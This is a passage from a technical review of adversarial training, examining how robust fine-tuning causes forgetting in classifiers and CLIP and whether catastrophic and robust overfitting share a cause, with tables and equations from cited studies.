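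Here θ* stands for the weights at the end of the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's answers on the earlier data depend on weight i. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have Fisher information of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss, while moving the second as far adds 0.0125. Training can therefore change the second weight almost freely, but changing the first helps only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds. EWC needs the old data only to calculate F, so later sessions do not have to train on that data again.

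EWC kept accuracy on the original training emails almost constant, but this saved less than two points compared with plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on altered test emails reached only 88.0%, more than eight points lower than with plain fine-tuning. The published standard deviations suggest that this difference is significant. Over five tests, they were 1.27 points for plain fine-tuning and 1.18 for EWC, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 94.8% to 97.9% and 86.5% to 89.5%. These intervals don't overlap, although the researchers said the confidence intervals mostly did and considered the difference insignificant.

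A fall of 1.74 points is too small to call catastrophic, and the researchers themselves call it slight, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network could no longer answer its old sums properly after one round of training on new ones. The fall still matters for a spam filter, because the error rate rose almost fivefold, from 0.45% to 2.19%. But these errors were on emails the filter had trained on. Before the attack, it classified 98.07% of new, unaltered emails correctly, so it ended up about as accurate on its training emails as it had originally been on new ones. Some of the fall may come from losing memorised details that didn't help with new emails. The retraining sets also included unaltered emails, which should have limited any forgetting.

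### Learning new classes in sequence

A network forgets far more when it has to learn new classes without most of the data for the old ones. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. A network learned the tasks in order and then had to classify images from all ten classes. In some runs, it also trained on a limited number of stored images from earlier tasks while learning each new one, a method called experience replay.

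The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop from the best accuracy on each earlier task to the final accuracy on that task, a score that Wang and Ding also defined. The results below are for unaltered images, with and without PGD training.

| Stored images | Forgetting, ordinary training | Forgetting, adversarial training | Final standard accuracy, ordinary training | Final standard accuracy, adversarial training |
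|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.39 points | 91.93 points | 19.66% | 19.34% |
| 200 | 60.00 points | 80.58 points | 48.80% | 28.18% |
| 5,120 | 15.35 points | 37.72 points | 83.34% | 61.88% |
| All classes trained together | – | – | 91.81% | 79.33% |

Adversarial training increased forgetting by more than 20 points with replay, and by about 13 to 35 points with three other replay methods. When no images were stored, the network forgot almost everything whether or not the training was adversarial. Its final accuracy was near 20%, as one would expect if it recognised only the last of five pairs of classes.

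These losses are real forgetting, because the networks had learned the earlier tasks. The published averages imply that with 200 stored images, both networks had at some point classified more than 90% of the earlier tasks' images correctly. Part of the decline comes from the test getting harder, since a network chooses between only two classes at first and among more later. When the researchers gave the network the pair of classes each image belonged to, forgetting was much lower, but adversarial training still raised it from 5.00 to 10.23 points.

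The last row of the table helps separate forgetting from the accuracy-robustness trade-off. When the network trained on all ten classes together, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by about 12 points. When the classes arrived in sequence, it lowered final accuracy by about 21 points with either number of stored images. As a rough estimate, the trade-off could explain a little over half of the 21-point drop, and the sequence of tasks could explain the rest.

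Mi and colleagues trace the extra forgetting to the way an attack changes the training gradient. For a wrong class k, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the network's score hₖ is simply the probability pₖ that the network gives that class:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = p_k$$

Training lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. Suppose a network already trained to recognize cats is now being trained on dogs. It gives an unaltered picture of a dog a probability of 0.05 for "cat", and an attack raises this to 0.40. The training step then lowers the "cat" score eight times as much. Repeated over thousands of pictures of dogs, with few stored pictures of cats to counteract it, this makes the network unlikely to answer "cat" for any picture.

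Their measurements fit this account. Attacked images consistently produced larger gradients than unaltered ones, especially near the start of each task. An earlier version of the paper reports that adversarial training on all the images speeds up forgetting, but that using it on the stored images alone reduces forgetting. The explanation predicts this too, because training on an attacked version of a stored cat picture lowers the scores of the newer classes.

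The researchers also designed a remedy that stores images that are hard for the attack to change and adjusts the class scores before computing the loss, so that new images lower the scores of old classes less. With 200 stored images, it reduced forgetting from 80.58 to 71.18 points under PGD training and from 77.25 to 33.40 points under TRADES. The TRADES result is well below the 60.00 points of forgetting in ordinary training with replay, so the remedy must also reduce forgetting that attacks don't cause. Its success therefore only partly supports the gradient explanation.

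Robustness also fell in the same runs. With 200 stored images, the adversarially trained network finished with 17.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.93% when training covered all the classes at once. Forgetting in this experiment reduced both standard and robust accuracy, so a definition that counts only the loss of standard accuracy does not fit it.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own wrong labels

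*AMUN* reports that fine-tuning on adversarial examples does not lead to catastrophic forgetting, which seems to conflict with these results. The method aims to make a network less confident about selected training images, as if it had never seen them. For each image, it looks for a nearby adversarial example by doubling the attack budget until the network gives a wrong answer, then fine-tunes the network on that example with the wrong answer as its label.

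In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a network on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and their adversarial copies. Its standard accuracy on test images was 91.67%, compared with 94.33% for a network trained from scratch without that 10%. When the procedure could also use the rest of the training set, standard accuracy was 93.45%.

The labels make this test much milder than adversarial training. Suppose the network gives an attacked picture of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.08 for "cat". If the label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.1, and the network has little to change. If the label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, and the network has to reverse its answer. Adversarial training always uses the correct label, so it requires this reversal for every image that fools the network.

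*AMUN* shows that the effect of training on adversarial examples depends on their labels. When the researchers replaced the network's wrong answers with different wrong labels chosen at random, test accuracy fell significantly, especially when they trained without the rest of the training set. Both sets of labels were wrong, but only the network's own answers agreed with what it had already learned. A network can therefore train on adversarial inputs without forgetting much, as long as the labels match its existing answers.

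### Vision-language models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It was pretrained on 400 million images with captions to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore classify images into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise, by comparing an image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the phrase with the closest embedding. This ability, called zero-shot classification, is a natural test for forgetting because it exists before any fine-tuning.

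In 2022, Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. It attacks ImageNet images with PGD and trains the image encoder to match the attacked images to the text for their correct class. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found that TeCoA considerably reduced zero-shot accuracy on other datasets. They gave two reasons. TeCoA considers only the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also compares only the directions of the embeddings, so their lengths can change arbitrarily.

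Their alternative, FARE, ignores the labels and tries to preserve the original embeddings:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the image encoder being trained, φ_orig is the original encoder, and z is any permitted alteration of the image x, including x itself. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder gives an image, attacked or not, nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping the embeddings close also preserves their similarity to any text, including the names of classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

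They tested the encoders inside OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two systems that connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and two image question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

| Image encoder | OpenFlamingo, unaltered images | LLaVA, unaltered images | LLaVA, attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
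| Original CLIP | 53.0 | 76.2 | 2.3 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 46.4 | 61.6 | 28.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 51.4 | 71.1 | 33.2 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 41.9 | 55.2 | 33.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 36.2 |

All four robust encoders did worse than the original on unaltered images. Some of this loss may come from a mismatch with the language models rather than from forgetting. The language models stayed fixed, so an encoder could still capture what is in a picture but express it in a form that the language model has not learned to use. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model could repair the damage from changed embedding lengths. If this restored the scores, it would mean that the encoder had kept the information.

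*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that ordinary fine-tuning also reduces CLIP's zero-shot ability. It found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, preserves substantially more zero-shot accuracy than training all the weights, even when both do about equally well on the new task. So the adversarial examples probably cause only part of the loss after TeCoA. Doubling the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered LLaVA's average score by about six points with both methods, so they do cause some of it.

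Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, blame the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. TeCoA replaces varied web images with ImageNet photographs and individual captions with one phrase for each class. Their method, AdvFLYP, instead attacks one million web images and trains the encoder to match each one to its own caption, as in pretraining. It can also penalize differences between the features of attacked images and those of the originals. They report that AdvFLYP outperforms earlier adversarial fine-tuning methods across 14 datasets and improves steadily with more web data.

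AdvFLYP resembles replay because it keeps training the encoder on something close to its original task. Its success is consistent with the idea that earlier methods cause forgetting by leaving that task out. But FARE also trains on ImageNet, and with a budget of 2/255 it lowered OpenFlamingo's average score on unaltered images by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 for TeCoA. Training on a narrow set of images therefore does not have to cause a large drop in performance if the training objective preserves the old embeddings.

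Recent papers on CLIP use different names for the problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) warns of both overfitting and "the forgetting of pre-trained knowledge", while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) calls TeCoA's problem overfitting. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao et al., 2025) says only that earlier methods may degrade zero-shot generalisation. Overfitting and forgetting are both reasonable names here, because an encoder that fits the ImageNet classes too closely can lose its ability to recognise other classes as a result.

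### The length of fine-tuning

A longer run gives a model more time to forget, but few of these experiments isolate the effect of training length. The study of BERT and RoBERTa tracked the distance between weights over many epochs but reported accuracy only at the most robust checkpoint. The spam-filter study measured accuracy after each retraining session, and Mi and colleagues calculated forgetting from accuracy after each task. In both cases, new data arrived as training continued, so the effect of the extra training can't be separated from the effect of the new data. *AMUN* tracked test accuracy over 20 epochs of fine-tuning, but it used the network's own wrong predictions as labels.

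Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two epochs and compared it only before and after. Fine-tuning with TeCoA at 2/255 lowered LLaVA's average score by 14.6 points, although it took only about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP originally. FARE, with the same images, budget and number of epochs, lowered the score by 5.1 points. The training objective can therefore greatly affect how much a model forgets, even when the length of training stays the same.

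## Do the losses share a cause?

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting may share part of their cause, but the evidence does not show that this cause also explains the lower standard accuracy of robust networks. Researchers have proposed that networks memorise training images, drop features that several classes share, or forget earlier adversarial examples. In each case they found a measurement that changes as robustness falls, but it is difficult to tell whether the change causes the loss or only accompanies it.

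### What a shared cause would predict

If a single process causes two losses, both should begin when that process begins, anything that starts the process should lead to both, and a remedy that stops it should prevent both.

If two losses begin at the same time, that is weak evidence that they share a cause, because a lot changes at once during training. When the learning rate drops tenfold, for example, a network starts to fit its training images much more closely, so almost any measure of fit changes. A shared remedy can also be weak evidence, because some remedies work on many kinds of loss. Early stopping limits both catastrophic and robust overfitting, but it would limit any loss that appears late in training, whatever the cause.

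An intervention that triggers a loss is more informative, especially if it changes only one thing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues triggered catastrophic overfitting by adding label-dependent patterns to images, but PGD training on the same kind of data did not collapse. So the patterns do not cause a loss of robustness in every kind of adversarial training.

### Sudden confidence about training images

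Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a behaviour, which they call over-memorization. The network suddenly becomes very confident about certain training images and stays confident even when training no longer uses them.

The researchers began with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%. A loss of 0.2 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.82. Removing these images from the rest of the run reduced the gap between training and test error from 4.84% to 4.63%. That is a reduction of only 0.21 percentage points. The final test errors had the same averages as these gaps, and their standard deviation across the three runs with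 removal was 0.19 points.

The result was clearer when the researchers removed two groups of easy images separately. Removing only the images that were already easy before the drop increased the gap to 5.57%, while removing only those that became easy afterwards reduced it to 4.42%. The average loss on these newly easy images rose by only 0.01 once training stopped using them, so the researchers describe the network's memory of them as persistent.

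The number of confident predictions also rose sharply when robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting began. This happened even on unaltered images, which neither PGD nor FGSM training uses. Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by the network's loss on the unaltered versions, then by its loss on the attacked versions. The tenth of images with the lowest loss, where the network was most confident, was 90% the same in both rankings, so a network that is confident about an attacked image is usually confident about the original too.

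The timing fits a shared cause, but other explanations fit it too. Catastrophic overfitting by definition includes a jump in accuracy under the training attack, so confidence about the FGSM images should rise too. In multi-step training, as in ordinary training, the learning rate drops just before the surge. Tests of a remedy are therefore more useful than the timing.

The remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization, starts halfway through training and checks the network's loss on each unaltered image. If the loss is below a threshold, one version leaves the image out of that update. Another version alters the image at random with AugMix or RandAugment, two standard tools for varying training images, until the loss rises above the threshold or the method reaches a set number of attempts. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training with a budget of 8/255.

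| Method | Multi-step training, 20-step PGD | Multi-step training, AutoAttack | Single-step training, 20-step PGD | Single-step training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.16% | 42.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Removing confident images | 52.52% | 32.90% | 47.09% | 17.10% |
| AugMix on all images | 47.71% | 44.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AugMix, repeated on confident images | 49.31% | 45.51% | 45.15% | 41.16% |
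| RandAugment on all images | 47.84% | 44.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RandAugment, repeated on confident images | 50.39% | 46.62% | 50.10% | 42.53% |

Repeated augmentation of confident images is the best candidate here for a remedy for both failures. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and reduced robust overfitting, but with AugMix, for example, robust accuracy under PGD still fell by about four points from its best checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, repeated AugMix did not prevent the collapse, but repeated RandAugment did.

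Removing confident images gave much worse results under AutoAttack than under PGD. In multi-step training, it left the network ten points less robust to AutoAttack than a network trained with no remedy. So the PGD figures are high partly because PGD missed some of the network's weaknesses.

The thresholds also make it doubtful that the method targets a special group of memorised images. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 in multi-step runs and 2.0 in single-step runs, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of only 0.22 and 0.14. For single-step training on CIFAR-100, the threshold was 4.6, or a probability of 0.01, the same as guessing evenly among the 100 classes. "High confidence" in these runs therefore covers almost any image the network has learned something about. Removing all such images is close to stopping training early, and on CIFAR-100 it left a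 standard accuracy of only 26.39%, compared with 60.28% without the method.

Lin and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts to the loss of the current batch, with the same setting for every kind of training. With this threshold, removal almost eliminated catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, cutting the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 42.17 points to 1.84. It only slightly reduced robust overfitting in multi-step training, where the drop went from 7.17 points to 6.26. If over-memorization were the main cause of both, removal should have helped both to a more similar degree.

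The researchers acknowledge that no theory yet explains the mechanisms behind these failures. Their explanation covers kinds of overfitting, but not the lower standard accuracy that comes with robust training. In their untreated multi-step runs on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 81.70% at the most robust checkpoint to 83.59% at the end, even though over-memorization had set in.

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, still treats over-memorization as behaviour common to all three kinds of overfitting, but it attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network do well in training without becoming robust. These claims are compatible, since failures with different causes can all make a network overconfident.

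### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that networks lose robustness when they stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks.

To measure this, the researchers looked at the last step of the network, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. Let g_k(x) be the strength of feature k in image x, and W_ik its weight in the score for class i. The product g_k(x)W_ik is then the feature's contribution to that score. The researchers listed these contributions for attacked test images of class i and averaged them to get a vector A_i. They compared the vectors of different classes using cosine similarity and added up the positive values:

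$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}, \qquad \text{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},\,0)$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. In a simplified network with three features (wheels, a car roof and a cargo box), contributions of (3, 4, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 4) for trucks give a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. If the contribution of wheels falls from 3 to 1 in both classes, the similarity drops to 1/17, or about 0.06. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so CAS is a sum over 90 ordered pairs and cannot exceed 90.

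The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs, and it was most robust at epoch 108. They later compared networks trained with three budgets.

| Budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, end | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
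| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With the usual budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. In single-step training, the score also rose until the best checkpoint, then fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, an average of about 0.02 per pair of classes. The researchers describe both declines as forgetting.

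One proposed explanation for the decline involves the training labels. Early in training, the loss is high, and any useful feature helps to reduce it. Later, a feature that cars share with trucks, such as wheels, becomes a problem because it raises the score for "truck" on every picture of a car, where the label gives "truck" a probability of zero. The network can reduce its training loss further by relying on features that belong to cars alone. But wheels also help it rule out birds and frogs, so dropping them makes the network easier to fool.

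A simplified model with three classes supports part of this argument. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. The classifier weights the class-specific features by w₁ and the shared features by w₂. The researchers proved that above a certain budget, minimising the worst-case loss sets w₂ to zero but keeps w₁ positive. They also proved that increasing w₂ from zero up to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to outscore a wrong one under attack. Training on this loss can therefore discard features that would have improved robustness.

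However, the theorems do not describe forgetting, because they concern the weights that minimise the loss, not the order in which a network acquires and loses features. The model also averages over the full data distribution, so it has none of the gap between training and test performance that defines robust overfitting.

The best evidence for a causal link in multi-step training is that the decline varies with the budget. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the drop in CAS after the best checkpoint shrank from 16.6 to 9.1, and the drop in robust accuracy shrank from 5.3 points to 3.2. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the researchers found no significant difference between the checkpoints. CAS also declined on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and in a vision transformer, which has a different network design.

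But robustness depends on more than this score. At a budget of 8/255, the network was less robust at epoch 10 than at the end, even though its CAS was higher (16.7 versus 9.0). Lost robustness could also cause the score to fall, because the researchers measured it on attacked images, and a successful attack may work by disrupting the features that the classes share. The value of 2.1 came from a network that had already collapsed, so it does not show whether the features disappeared before the robustness did. Measuring the score every few batches, as Pan did with the directions of FGSM and PGD perturbations, would help to show which was lost first.

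Their experiment with knowledge distillation comes closer to testing the cause. Distillation trains a network to match another network's probabilities, which can preserve the resemblance between cars and trucks, whereas an ordinary label gives the wrong class a probability of zero. With distillation, the score hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was milder. However, softer labels also discourage overconfidence, so the benefit may not come from the shared features. A more direct test would reward or penalise the similarity itself without changing the labels.

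The explanation does not cover the loss of standard accuracy. Ordinary training gave much lower CAS values than adversarial training, although in this case the researchers measured them on unaltered images. Ordinary networks are still more accurate on such images, so a network can evidently reach high standard accuracy with few shared features.

### Imitating earlier checkpoints

Wang and Ding suggest in *Exploring The Forgetting in Adversarial Training* that forgetting earlier adversarial examples weakens a network. If so, a remedy for forgetting should also reduce robust overfitting.

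Their remedy saves a copy of the network every 20 epochs. Later in training, each saved copy classifies the current adversarial examples, and a penalty discourages the network from giving very different answers:

$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}},\, y) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j w_j\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, p)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here p is the list of class probabilities from the network being trained, and p_j is the list from saved copy j. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two lists differ and is zero when they match. The weight w_j is the probability that copy j gives to the correct class, so a copy has less weight on images it gets wrong. If two copies give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct class, the first gets three times the weight of the second. The penalty strength λ was 0.5.

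The researchers repeated their test on stored adversarial examples. The table compares the final network's accuracy on examples from the first and last of the five stages.

| Dataset | Stage 1 examples, no remedy | Stage 1 examples, with remedy | Stage 5 examples, no remedy | Stage 5 examples, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 92.54% | 90.21% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 86.17% | 89.35% | 95.17% |
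| SVHN | 88.61% | 92.17% | 90.18% | 97.89% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98% | 72.53% | 75.83% | 88.56% |

Accuracy rose on every collection, including the stage 5 examples, which no later stage could have made the network forget. The gap between the two collections grew from 1.85 points to 5.66 on CIFAR-10, and it also grew on SVHN. It shrank by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one point on TinyImageNet. The remedy thus seems to make the network's predictions steadier in general, with little sign that it particularly protects what the network learned early.

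Robust overfitting also decreased. In TRADES training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 0.58 points after the best checkpoint with the remedy and by 3.28 points without it. The decline shrank from 2.23 points to 0.37 on CIFAR-100 and from 1.92 to 0.61 on SVHN. These results fit Wang and Ding's conjecture that forgetting is part of the cause.

The researchers' own comparison with other remedies for forgetting gives a reason for doubt. Replay should treat forgetting most directly, because it trains the network on the old examples again. They tested four replay methods with room for 500,000 stored examples, about ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. PGD training alone reached 47.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The replay methods reached between 47.11% and 48.11%, and their standard accuracy was two to three points lower than that of PGD training alone.

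Methods that restrict how the network changes did better. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changes to important weights, reached 49.53%. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to imitate an earlier copy of itself, reached 50.45%, and Wang and Ding's method reached 51.63%. The contrast was weaker with TRADES, where the best replay method came within about a percentage point of Wang and Ding's.

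These figures are from the best checkpoints, so they do not show whether replay slows the decline that follows. Stored examples may also be poor training material, because they target weights the network no longer has. But replay greatly reduced forgetting when Mi and colleagues trained networks on new classes in sequence. Replay's small effect here suggests that imitation helps mainly by restraining the network, not by restoring lost examples.

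### Forgetting on purpose

*The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* appears to contradict Wang and Ding, because its method, FOMO, reduces robust overfitting by making the network forget. Starting at epoch 105 of PGD training, shortly after the first learning-rate drop, FOMO resets a random 3.5% of the weights in the later layers every five epochs.

FOMO has two further parts. A second, more stable network holds a moving average of the training network's weights, and researchers use this stable network after training. A consistency penalty keeps the training network's outputs close to the stable network's on both ordinary and attacked images. The researchers added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10.

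| Method | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, best | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, last | Decline under PGD, points | Decline under AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.32% | 44.44% | 7.88 | 5.12 |
| With resets | 52.32% | 48.86% | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| With resets and averaging | 55.41% | 52.80% | 2.61 | 1.59 |
| With resets, averaging and the penalty | 56.68% | 56.46% | 0.22 | 0.09 |

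Resetting weights alone removed more than half of the decline under PGD. If every kind of forgetting damaged robustness, it should have made the decline worse.

However, the two studies use the word "forgetting" differently. In FOMO, a forgetting step is anything that lowers robust accuracy on the training images without reducing it to the level of chance. Wang and Ding measure whether the network still classifies stored adversarial examples correctly. A network could lose memorised details of individual training images but keep features that help it resist many perturbations.

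An experiment by the FOMO researchers supports this distinction. They reset half the weights in one block of layers at a time. Resetting later layers narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but resetting early layers did not, and often lowered robust accuracy on test images. The researchers attribute the difference to early layers holding more general features and later layers having more capacity to memorise.

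Weight averaging cannot explain why both methods work. Wang and Ding's method saves whole copies of the network and does not average their weights. In the FOMO study, averaging without resets or a penalty raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.92%, but it did not prevent robust overfitting, and accuracy fell to 43.82% by the end of training.

A more likely common factor is the penalty that ties the network's outputs to those of another copy of itself. This penalty is Wang and Ding's whole remedy, and in FOMO it removed nearly all the decline that remained after resets and averaging. The copy's probabilities also act as softer labels, so the benefit fits the idea that robust overfitting comes from memorising overconfident labels.

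Resets may also work by repeatedly undoing part of the network's fit to the training images. With the full FOMO method, final robust accuracy on those images was 69%, compared with 92% for ordinary PGD training. The two studies' results are therefore compatible if robust overfitting depends mainly on how closely the network fits its training data. Testing a FOMO network on Wang and Ding's stored examples would further separate the explanations. If the resets reduced robust overfitting while the network forgot more of those examples, forgetting them could not be the main cause.

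### Losses and remedies that come apart

Each failure can occur without the other. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Xie and colleagues, seven-step PGD training did not collapse, and the difference between the network's outputs for FGSM and PGD images stayed stable. Yet robust overfitting is most common in long PGD runs, so it evidently does not require a weak attack to break down.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise distinguish catastrophic overfitting from overfitting to the training set. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cause specific to catastrophic overfitting. It separates single-step perturbations into information about the data and "self-information", which is information about the network that produced them. Each channel in a network detects one pattern across the image. On this account, when a network learns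 to recognise self-information, the channels that detect it become dominant and suppress those that respond to the data.

This "self-fitting" resembles the backdoor account, since in both the network learns to use information in the perturbation instead of becoming robust to it. He et al. also extend catastrophic overfitting to multi-step training, so the number of attack steps may not be the fundamental difference between the two failures. But their explanation still depends on the perturbations, whereas the evidence on robust overfitting points to particular training images and their labels.

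Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 makes catastrophic overfitting more likely, but it made robust overfitting milder in the cross-class study.

Remedies for one kind of loss also often fail against the other. In Rice and colleagues' runs, a smaller FGSM step prevented the collapse but not the gradual decline in robust accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that applying AugMix or RandAugment to all images eased robust overfitting but did not stop the collapse. They also cite earlier studies in which remedies for ordinary and robust overfitting were not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

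Weight perturbation is a partial exception. Training a network to withstand small changes to its own weights reduces robust overfitting, and Lin's thesis uses an adaptive form of this technique to disrupt the shortcuts behind catastrophic overfitting. Both failures may involve solutions that small weight changes can disrupt, which would explain why the same technique helps with both, even if the network reached those solutions for different reasons.

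Standard accuracy is harder still to fit into a common explanation. In Lin and colleagues' single-step runs on CIFAR-10, the network trained without a remedy collapsed but classified 87.77% of ordinary images correctly. The two networks trained with repeated augmentation, which prevented the collapse, scored 84.31% and 84.52%. If a single process caused both catastrophic overfitting and the low standard accuracy of robust networks, it would have to raise standard accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second.
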